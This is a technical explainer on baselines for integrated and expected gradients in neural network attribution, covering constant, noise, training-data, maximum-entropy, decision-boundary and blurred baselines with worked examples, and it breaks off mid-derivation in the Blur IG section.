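# Choosing a baseline for integrated and expected gradients: blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and training data

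## Integrated gradients, expected gradients and why they need a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) and expected gradients (EG) explain a single output of a neural network, such as the score an image classifier gives the label "goldfinch" for one image. Both methods give every feature of the input an attribution score. In an image, the features are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. People usually view the full set of scores, called the attribution map, as a picture the same size as the original.

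Both methods measure how much each input feature raises or lowers the network's output relative to a reference input, the baseline. IG uses a single baseline, very often an all-black image, while EG averages over many, typically images from the training set. Different baselines can produce quite different maps for the same network and image.

IG comes from an idea in economics. Since the 1970s economists have had a rule, the Aumann–Shapley method, for splitting the cost of a joint project among its users. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, adapted this kind of cost sharing to work out how much of a change each variable caused. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan at Google applied it to neural networks in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and gave IG its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Erion, Janizek and colleagues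 (2019) at the University of Washington introduced EG in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* because they needed a method that took less computation and did not depend on one chosen baseline. Three of that group, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), then compared baselines for image classifiers in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in the online journal Distill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe IG as the most widely used method that adds up gradients along a path.

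### Why the gradient alone is not enough

An attribution method has to turn one number, the model's output, into a score for each feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this problem has infinitely many solutions. Extra requirements are therefore needed to narrow the choice.

In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value to the output. The closest equivalent to a weight in a neural network is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. So the obvious first attempt at measuring each feature's importance is to compute the gradient at the input.

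This fails when the output has saturated, meaning it has stopped rising and become flat. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only variable. Sarpong and Commey show a similar problem with a smoother function, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to about 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ but has a gradient of only 0.034 at $x=1$.

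Real classifiers saturate too. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues fed thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to a trained GoogLeNet classifier at every brightness from black up to the original. The winning label's score rose and then flattened for all thirty, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores flattened even before the softmax, the network's last step, which turns them into probabilities between 0 and 1. The researchers guessed that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned to use those features well, so a good model may be especially prone to saturation.

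One of their pictures shows the consequence. GoogLeNet labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose to 0.9966, so those high-gradient pixels were irrelevant to the label.

Attributions based on the gradient at the endpoint also fail to add up to the change in the output. Sun and Sundararajan consider a firm whose import bill is the product of the quantity it buys, the price per unit and the exchange rate. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill grows from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the new values assigns 18 to quantity, 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate. The total is 130.5, about 50% more than the actual change. Averaging the derivatives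 along the straight line from the old values to the new ones, then multiplying by each change, gives shares of about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

### The integrated gradients formula

IG applies the same remedy to a network. Write $f$ for the network's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{IG}(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

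The expression inside $f$ is a blend of the two inputs. It equals the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and in between it lies on the straight line that joins them. With a black baseline, the blend at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the photograph at 30 per cent of its brightness. The integral averages the gradient for feature $i$ over this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's difference from the baseline.

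This solves the saturation problem. For the ReLU function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the IG score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the full rise in the output. For $1 - e^{-5x}$, the score is also the full rise, 0.993.

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it adds up gradients at a finite number of points along the line. Each gradient evaluation is one sample, and the number of samples is a natural measure of how much compute any baseline method needs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 samples were usually enough.

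### Completeness

The property that makes the scores more than a ranking is completeness: they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. Then

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{(chain rule)},$$

$$\sum_i \phi_i^{IG}(x, x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x') .$$

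As the first line shows, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

The theorem needs a condition on $f$, and the usual one, from the 2017 paper, is slightly too loose. It requires $f$ to be differentiable almost everywhere, but a line has no volume in a space of many dimensions, so such a function can still have a kink at every point on the line between the baseline and the input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has a kink everywhere on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that completeness holds if $f$ is continuously differentiable, or if $f$ has bounded slope on an open domain and is differentiable at almost every point of each line between a baseline and an input. In practice, using too few samples causes more error, which can be checked with the completeness gap, the amount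 by which the computed scores miss the correct total.

Every smooth path from baseline to input gives attributions with the same sum, but different paths can divide that sum differently among the features. For example, the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so IG gives it the whole 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each of them a half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles in the function and have identical values in the input and in the baseline.

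### A worked example

For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$. The output is $0.64 + 1.8 = 2.44$ at the input $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The gradient of $f$ is $(2x_1, 3)$. On the line from the baseline, $x_1$ equals $0.8\alpha$, so the gradient for $x_1$ is $1.6\alpha$, which averages 0.8. Multiplying this by the distance 0.8 gives an attribution of 0.64. The gradient for $x_2$ is 3 everywhere, and multiplying it by the distance 0.6 gives 1.8. The two attributions sum to 2.44, as completeness requires. Using only the gradient at the input would have given $x_1$ an attribution of $1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.28$, twice the right amount.

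These scores are exactly the two terms of the function. For any function that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, IG gives each feature its own change in value, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, proved that for such functions this is the only attribution that meets the usual axioms, whatever the path. The example is therefore useful for studying baselines, because only the baseline can change the answer. It is also easier than a real network, where features interact.

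When features interact, the baseline affects how credit is divided among them as well as the total credit. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, because they explain different changes in the input.

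### Missingness

The baseline is usually supposed to represent the absence of the features. To decide whether something is to blame for an outcome, people likewise imagine the situation without it. In the game theory behind IG, absence is clearly defined because a player is either in a coalition or out of it. But every input to a neural network has to hold some number, so someone has to decide which number stands for "missing". The literature calls this decision missingness.

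Zero is the common choice, but Sturmfels and colleagues use a medical thought experiment to show how it can go wrong. Suppose a model trained on health records has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts a high risk for a patient with a reading of 0, which would be fatal. If we explain this prediction using IG with an all-zeros baseline, the patient's blood sugar differs from the baseline by $0 - 0 = 0$. The most important feature therefore receives a score of zero, no matter how steep the gradient is. Checking completeness does not reveal the error, because the scores still sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and for the baseline, which also has a fatal blood sugar of 0.

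IG multiplies by the difference between a feature's value and its baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero. This is the right score if the baseline value means "absent", and some axiom systems require it. It is a problem when the baseline is 0 and 0 is a real reading with its own meaning, which Wang and colleagues note is often the case in tabular data. For the same reason, IG with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero.

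Earth scientists often use an average state instead. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies IG to a weather and climate model with the climatological mean of each field as the baseline. A positive score then means that a feature pushed the forecast above the model's output for the average climate, a comparison meteorologists can interpret. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts the explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which comparison the scores describe, but warns that in high dimensions the mean may be a state that never occurs. Its test on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, also shows a milder form of the blind spot. With the mean state as baseline, all the variables look unimportant near the centre of the system's orbit, because the scores are multiplied by the difference from the mean, which is small there.

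### Expected gradients

EG replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$ of baselines and averages the IG scores over it. Erion and colleagues used the training data as $D$, on the reasoning that when one does not know a feature's value, the values it takes in the data are the natural range of possibilities. In symbols,

$$\phi_i^{EG}(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D}\big[\phi_i^{IG}(x, x')\big] = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

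The second form looks like a mere rewriting, but it is what makes EG affordable. An integral over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is the same thing as an average over values of $\alpha$ picked uniformly at random, so the average over the line and the average over baselines merge into one. There is no need to compute a full IG map for every baseline. Each sample draws one baseline $x'^{(j)}$ from $D$ and one position $\alpha^{(j)}$ on the line, evaluates a single gradient there, and multiplies by the difference. The estimate is the mean of $k$ such samples:

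$$\hat\phi_i^{EG}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\big) \times \frac{\partial f\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

In the worked example, suppose one sample draws the baseline (0.5, 0.2) and $\alpha = 0.25$. The point on the line is (0.575, 0.3), the gradient there is (1.15, 3), and the differences between the input and the baseline are 0.3 and 0.4. The sample therefore contributes 0.345 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for $x_2$. Exact IG for that baseline is 0.39 and 1.2, so the sample is 0.045 too low for $x_1$, where the function is curved, and exact for $x_2$, where it is linear. A sample with the same baseline and $\alpha = 0.75$ would contribute 0.435 for $x_1$, and averaging the two would give the exact value.

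Erion and colleagues needed a fast method because they wanted to penalise a network during training whenever its attributions looked wrong, for example when neighbouring pixels received very different scores. Recomputing IG at every training step takes far too long; they cite earlier work in which it made training up to 30 times slower. With EG, a single sample per input per step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. A map for one image has no later steps to average over, so it takes many more samples. The group used 100 for its maps of small images.

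EG satisfies a modified form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the output at the input minus the *average* output over the baselines. The blood-sugar problem also eases, since few patients in the training data have a reading of 0, so the difference between input and baseline is almost never zero. But somebody still has to choose $D$, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging has only postponed the problem. Besides training images, they tried uniform and Gaussian noise as distributions, as well as constant colours, a blurred copy of the input and an image as far from the input as valid pixel values allow. They used 500 samples for each method and left the comparison across sample counts, blur widths and noise levels to future work.

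## Constant baselines and baselines the model treats as neutral

The simplest baseline is an image of a single colour. Any pixel of that colour scores zero, such as a black pixel against a black baseline.

### The colour blind spot

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies IG with a black baseline to a photograph of a killer whale, which the Inception V4 classifier labels correctly and with high confidence. The black parts of the whale receive no importance. In an interactive figure, readers can pick another colour from a picture as the baseline, and pixels of that colour then lose their importance, even where they belong to the main object.

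The worked example behaves in the same way. The function was $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ and the input was $(0.8, 0.6)$, where the output is 2.44. Treat the two features as pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 2.44 |
| Grey (0.6, 0.6) | 2.16 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
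| White (1, 1) | 4 | −0.36 | −1.2 | −1.56 |

With the white baseline both scores turn negative, because the function rises with brightness and both pixels are darker than white. With the grey baseline $x_2$ scores zero, although its gradient is 3 everywhere. All three rows satisfy completeness.

The change of sign would not show in many published maps. Sturmfels and colleagues, for instance, add up the scores of a pixel's three colour channels and plot the absolute value. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, object to this practice in medical work. If a classifier separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients and one feature is the volume of the hippocampus, a doctor needs to know which way a larger volume pushes the prediction.

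IG's inventors acknowledged the blind spot, and it can reasonably be defended. An attribution method should not highlight missing features, so if black means a feature is missing, black pixels should score zero.

The reply works only if black means "nothing here" to the network. In the grey row of the table, $x_2$ scores zero, yet lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces the output by 1.5, more than half its value. The zero is correct as a comparison with 0.6, but it doesn't mean that the feature is unimportant. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, so black is one of the two classes. Black may not be neutral even for handwritten digits on a black background, since the gap on the left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. Averaging over many baselines, as EG does, reduces the problem.

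It is also easy to use a baseline of the wrong colour by accident. Networks usually receive rescaled pixel values, so an input of all zeros may not be black. Tan rescaled MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that its pixel values run from −0.42 to 2.82. An all-zeros input is then dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white.

This difference matters in a test devised by Kindermans and colleagues, who add a constant to every input and adjust the network's first layer to cancel it, so that the outputs stay the same. The explanations should stay the same too. Tan repeated the test with a shift of 0.5, and the map made with an all-zeros baseline changed, because zero now represented a different shade. The map made with a black baseline did not change, because Tan defined black as the lowest value in the input, which moves with the shift. Adding 0.5 to the all-zeros baseline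 restored its original map. Tan could not recover the map after a cross-shaped shift, which adds 0.5 to only some pixels. A single-colour baseline cannot match such a shift, but the IG formula implies that adding the same cross to the baseline would give exactly the original map.

### The maximum-distance baseline

The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot for pixels close to their baseline. It is the valid image with the greatest L1 distance from the input, meaning the largest sum of absolute differences over all pixel values. Each value contributes separately to this sum, so on a scale from 0 to 1, every value below 0.5 gets the baseline 1 and every value above 0.5 gets the baseline 0. Every value is then at least half the full range from its baseline.

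The maximum-distance baseline, however, looks like a negative of the original image. Bright areas become black, dark areas become white, and the outline of the object stays visible. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that this baseline contains a lot of information about the input, so the attribution no longer explains the prediction relative to a lack of information. Tan makes the same objection and found that it scored lowest of all the IG baselines in ablation tests on two MNIST networks.

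Another problem is that the maximum-distance baseline switches sharply at 0.5, so two neighbouring pixels of almost the same shade, which the model treats alike, can get opposite scores. In the worked example both pixels are brighter than 0.5, so this baseline is black. But if $x_2$ were 0.51, its score would be $3 \times (0.51 - 0) = 1.53$, and at 0.49, where the baseline is white, it would be $3 \times (0.49 - 1) = -1.53$.

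### Maximum entropy

Black, white and random images look empty to people, and the average training image is typical of the data. Tan argues that neither fact shows whether the model treats an input as neutral, and the model is what the attribution is supposed to explain. Tan proposes using the input about which the model is least certain.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's output. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c(x)$, the entropy is

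$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x) \log p_c(x),$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum-entropy baseline is the input that makes $H$ as large as possible. To find it, Tan starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the entropy. This needs doing only once per model, since the same baseline serves for every image. Tan also tested a simpler version, which searches only among images of one colour.

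Tan's first check used small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label, so the right explanation was known. Tan ran IG with every constant baseline in the valid range and measured how far each map was from that explanation. The error was smallest near the baseline value where the entropy peaked.

The correct explanation is unknown on MNIST, so Tan compared each constant baseline's map with a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods. For two networks, the baseline that agreed best with the vote was almost exactly at the entropy peak. For two others, whose peaks were far from zero, the best baselines shifted towards the peak but did not reach it. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data, because a map can agree with other attribution methods without being accurate, and IG was one of the 17.

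Tan's ablation test is open to a similar complaint, since it fills removed pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline and uses the rise in entropy as the score. Even so, the method didn't always score highest. Its full version had the best average on a small fully connected MNIST network, 0.321 against 0.274 for the best competitors from outside the method. On ResNet-18, a larger network trained on small colour photographs, Gaussian noise scored slightly higher, at 0.451 against 0.445.

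A more basic difficulty is that many inputs can be equally neutral. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the worked example's $f$ is above 2, answers "no" when it is below 2, and is undecided at 2. The points $(0, 2/3)$ and $(1, 1/3)$ both give $f = 2$. With the first as baseline, the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ gets scores of 0.64 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$. With the second, it gets −0.36 and 0.8. Any neutral baseline gives this input scores that sum to 0.44, but these two baselines disagree about which feature supports the answer.

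### The nearest point on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues narrow the choice further. In their view, the best baseline lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of one half. It should also lie within the range of the data and be as close as possible to the input being explained.

They want the baseline close to the input because a line from a distant baseline may cross the decision boundary several times. The network's gradient tends to be large at each crossing, so IG would add up gradients from parts of the boundary that have little to do with the input. They want the baseline within the data because a network's behaviour far from its training examples is unreliable.

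The Informed Baseline Search algorithm starts at some input and checks which class the network predicts. It then picks a random training example of the other class and moves towards it, taking a large step if the network is confident and a small one if the two class probabilities are close. It repeats these steps until the probabilities are equal. The user runs the search many times and takes the boundary point nearest to the input.

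Morasso and colleagues tried this on four artificial datasets, from two-feature problems to simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 were informative. The boundary points they found agreed with the boundaries drawn by two existing visualisation tools, except on a spiral dataset, where one of the tools misplaced the boundary. IG gave only positive scores with the nearest boundary point as the baseline, but both positive and negative scores with more distant or random baselines. Morasso and colleagues regard the positive scores as a sign of reliability.

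The scores come out positive because the shortest line from the input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it runs in the direction of the gradient there. Each feature's difference from the baseline then has the same sign as its gradient, and their product is positive. A score can still be negative if the gradient changes direction along the line. In the worked example, the nearest point on the boundary $f = 2$ is about $(0.742, 0.483)$, and the scores are 0.09 and 0.35.

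But a method that makes nearly every score positive can hardly reveal evidence against a prediction. A linear model shows how much is lost. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the boundary is at $f = 0$, the nearest boundary point is $x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$, and the score of feature $i$ is

$$w_i (x_i - x'_i) = f(x)\, \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

Each feature's share of the total depends only on the weights. With weights of 1 and 3, the features get 10% and 90% of the credit for every input. A doctor asking why the model flagged one patient would get the same breakdown as for every other patient. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this because they judged the maps mainly by their signs. They also covered only two-class problems, and the paper leaves tests on real data to future work.

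### A path through the model's predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify only the prediction at the far end of the path, in which all classes are equally likely, rather than a fixed baseline image. An algorithm then finds the images that lead to that prediction.

They first choose a path for the predictions. The square roots of a prediction's class probabilities define a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares sum to 1. The shortest path between two predictions is an arc on this sphere. For a 1,000-class classifier that is certain of its answer, the predicted class has a probability of about 0.52 halfway along the arc. IG's straight line through pixel space usually changes the prediction much less evenly. In one example that Martino and Tschiatschek plot, most of the change happens close to the baseline.

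FRInGe then starts from the original image and alters its pixels so that the network's prediction follows the arc, one waypoint at a time. Limits on each step keep the prediction and the image from changing too fast, and smoothness penalties discourage speckled changes. The attribution is the sum of the gradients along this path, each multiplied by the corresponding pixel change.

In a comparison with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe's clearest success was on a test that restores a blurred image's pixels in order of importance and checks whether the share of attribution restored keeps pace with the model's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary IG. BlurIG, which follows a path of increasingly blurred images, did better on the simpler tests that count only the order of the pixels,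 perhaps because those tests also blur the image. FRInGe was 5 to 22 times slower than IG with 300 samples, and took 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 3 for IG.

The path often ends before the prediction becomes neutral. On ResNet-50, even without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction was on average about as concentrated as an even split over 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tended to leave the prediction further from neutral. With the limit, the scores for ResNet-50 also differed from their correct total by 42% on average, compared with only 1% for ResNet-18.

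### A neutral output from an informative input

Martino and Tschiatschek's ablation study also shows a weakness in defining absence by the model's output. When they removed the smoothness penalties and followed the gradient directly, the network became much less certain, but the image still looked almost the same to a person. Tiny speckled changes were enough, as in adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them. An image of a goldfinch can thus produce a neutral prediction with the goldfinch still in it. If IG used that image as its baseline, the differences $x_i - x'_i$ would consist of speckle, and so would the attribution map.

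The smoothness penalties reduce the problem by favouring paths whose changes look natural in a photograph. This relies on an assumption about images that does not come from the model's predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the path depends on how the input is represented, and that other kinds of data would need their own penalties.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) propose fixing the baseline input without requiring a neutral output. Their example is DETR, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each a class score. DETR produces boxes and scores even for a completely black image, so a baseline with black pixels can't also have zero for every box coordinate and class score. Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to work backwards from a chosen output to an input, so they feed in the black image and use the resulting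 output as the reference.

They overstate the difficulty for classifiers. Tan's search and Informed Baseline Search both find inputs with a chosen output, although FRInGe's missed endpoints show that this can be hard on large networks. They argue for black because people and models both read images as pixel values, with zero as the implicit starting point. Rescaling the inputs weakens this argument, since zero is then no longer black, and the killer whale is a problem either way. They also propose judging attributions by the error between the result and the quantity it should explain. This usefully checks the calculation but can't favour one baseline over another, because exact IG satisfies completeness with all of them.

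### Absent words in language models

Absence is harder to represent in text than in images, because text has no colour scale. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, suggests an all-zeros embedding as the baseline for text, but there may be no token with that embedding.

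In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) solve this by training the model on a token that stands for a missing word. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling gaps. During training, a mask token replaces anywhere from none to all of the words, and the model has to reconstruct the originals from what is left. The model therefore sees the mask token constantly, and only where a word is unknown. To measure how much a word matters, the researchers replace it with the mask token and see how far the output's score falls.

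Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Standard training includes no gaps, so the model has no learned state for a missing word. Replacing a word with a zero vector or a random token gives the model an unfamiliar input, and the change in output may reflect that unfamiliarity more than the word's importance. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work added masking when fine-tuning an existing model, though they expect weaker guarantees from this than from masking throughout training.

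A mask token still has problems as a baseline. It marks a place where some word belongs, which is different from having no word there. The model may also predict the hidden word from its neighbours, so when two words carry the same information, masking either one may barely change the output. For IG, the mask token itself would be familiar to the model, but the straight line between it and the input passes through blends of word and mask embeddings that the model never saw in training.

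## The blurred-image baseline and the width of the blur

An image classifier has no mask token, but blurring can remove information from an image without replacing it with a single colour. A blurred photograph of a goldfinch still has a yellow patch, but the feathers and beak are gone. IG with a blurred baseline compares each image with a blurred copy of itself, so every image has its own baseline.

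A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. The blur width $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of that curve in pixels. At $\sigma_b = 10$, about 86% of the weight lies within 20 pixels of the center.

### Blur as a way to delete

The blurred baseline comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They looked for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion would make a classifier's score drop sharply. Part of an image cannot simply be deleted, so they tried replacing the region with an average colour, random noise or a blur of width 10.

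Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur to a constant colour or noise because their search algorithm could exploit the other two. Instead of finding the pixels that mattered, it could lower the score by drawing patterns that disrupted the network's classification. In one photograph, with a constant colour as the replacement, it left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. Blur creates such contrasts less easily than constant colours or noise. However, blurring does not always lower the score. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over a truck's back bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

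They used blur to fill in removed pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adapted it as a baseline for IG, on the grounds that a blurred image matches people's intuition of missing information.

### What IG multiplies the gradient by

With a blurred baseline, the difference $x - x'$ in the IG formula becomes $x - G_{\sigma_b} * x$, the image minus its blurred copy. This subtraction keeps fine detail and discards broad areas of colour, which is why photo editors use it to sharpen pictures. For stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_b^2/\lambda^2}$ and the difference keeps the rest. At $\sigma_b = 20$, the difference keeps 99% of the contrast when the stripes repeat every 40 pixels, but only 18% when they repeat every 200.

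The two-pixel example from the earlier sections used the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ and the input $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the pixels are neighbours and a strong blur turns both into their average, the baseline is $(0.7, 0.7)$. Then $x_1$ scores $0.64 - 0.49 = 0.15$ and $x_2$ scores $3 \times (0.6 - 0.7) = -0.3$. With a black baseline $x_2$ had the larger score, 1.8, but here its score is negative because it is darker than its neighbour. If both pixels had been 0.6, blurring would not have changed them, and both would have scored zero.

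### Very narrow and very wide blurs

For a narrow blur, the difference can be worked out with a Taylor expansion. The blurred value at position $p$ is the average of $x(p + u)$, where the offset $u$ follows the bell curve. Expanding around $p$ gives

$$x(p+u) \approx x(p) + u \cdot \nabla x(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} H(p)\, u ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term averages to zero, since offsets to the left and right cancel. In the last term, each direction has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the cross terms cancel. The result is

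$$x - G_{\sigma_b} * x \approx -\frac{\sigma_b^2}{2}\, \nabla^2 x .$$

The Laplacian, $\nabla^2 x$, is the sum of the horizontal and vertical second derivatives of brightness. It is zero where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, and large where brightness changes abruptly, so it is a classic edge detector. With a narrow blur, IG therefore multiplies the gradient by an edge map.

Narrow blurs also bring back the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve. The baseline is almost the same as the input, so the gradient at every point on the path is close to the gradient at the input. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which shrinks towards zero as the blur narrows, but a plot of the map may not show this because plotting software usually rescales the values.

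As the blur widens, the blurred image tends to a single colour, which Wang and colleagues give as the image's mean value. The baseline is then a constant colour again, so pixels of that colour receive zero attribution.

The limit of a very wide blur depends on how the software fills in pixels beyond the image's borders. If it reflects the image, the limit is the mean colour. If it repeats the border pixels, the limit is the average of the four corner pixels, because nearly all the blur's weight falls beyond the corners. If it pads with zeros, the limit is black, or whatever shade zero represents after rescaling.

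Zero padding also distorts the blurred image at moderate widths. Half of the blur's weight falls outside the image at a border, and three quarters at a corner. For a photograph of a plain white wall, the image and its blurred baseline would differ by 0.5 along the borders and 0.75 at the corners, even though the wall has no edges. Dividing each blurred value by the share of weight that fell inside the image removes these false differences.

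### Flat regions inside an object

Between these limits, the blur width decides how far into an object the map can reach. Take a long straight edge with black (0) on one side and white (1) on the other. At distance $d$ from the edge on the white side, the blurred value is $\Phi(d/\sigma_b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference is therefore

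$$x - x' = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma_b).$$

On the white side of a sharp black-white edge, the image minus its Gaussian-blurred baseline is 0.5 at the edge, 0.16 one blur width away and 0.02 two blur widths away. The black side has the same values with a minus sign.

Blurring changes the middle of a small object more because the object has edges on every side. At the centre of a white disc of radius $R$ on a black background, the difference between the image and the blurred baseline is $e^{-R^2/(2\sigma_b^2)}$. The table gives values for some blur widths.

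| Blur width $\sigma_b$ (pixels) | 10 pixels inside a straight edge | 40 pixels inside a straight edge | Centre of a disc of radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With a blur width of 10, the middle of the disc gets almost no credit, however steep the gradient is there. The same is true of the middle of the killer whale's flank. A black baseline gives the flank no credit because it is black, while a narrow blur gives the middle almost none because it is smooth, whatever its colour. Sturmfels and colleagues mention this bias towards fine detail as a drawback of the blurred baseline.

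Whether a focus on edges is a fault depends on the network. Classifiers get much of their information from edges and textures, so a map that concentrates on edges may be right. But a network could also recognise a lemon partly by its expanse of yellow, and a narrow blur leaves that yellow in the baseline. The map would then correctly show what the fine detail added, but miss much of why the network classified the image as a lemon.

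The blur width is in pixels, so its effect depends on the image size. Enlarging an image from 224 to 448 pixels across doubles the disc's radius from 30 to 60, and at $\sigma_b = 20$ the difference at its centre falls from 0.32 to 0.01. Restoring the difference to 0.32 would require a blur width of 40. A blur width of 20 is about 7% of the width of a 299-pixel image, the usual input size for the Inception V4 network that Sturmfels and colleagues used, but 71% of the width of a 28-pixel MNIST image.

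Martino and Tschiatschek make the blur window in their ablation tests proportional to the image's resolution. This doesn't account for the size of the object, since a bird can fill one photograph and take up only a corner of another with the same resolution.

### Blur IG

The blurred baseline is easy to confuse with Blur IG, the method Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) propose in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. With a blurred baseline, IG follows a straight line from the blurred copy to the sharp original. Halfway along, the image is an even mixture of the two, so all the fine detail is already visible at half strength or more. Blur IG instead starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually reduces the blur, so fine detail appears only towards the end.

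Let $x^{(t)}$ be the image after a blur with $t = 2\sigma^2$, so that $t = 0$ gives the original. Blur IG adds up the gradients as $t$ falls:

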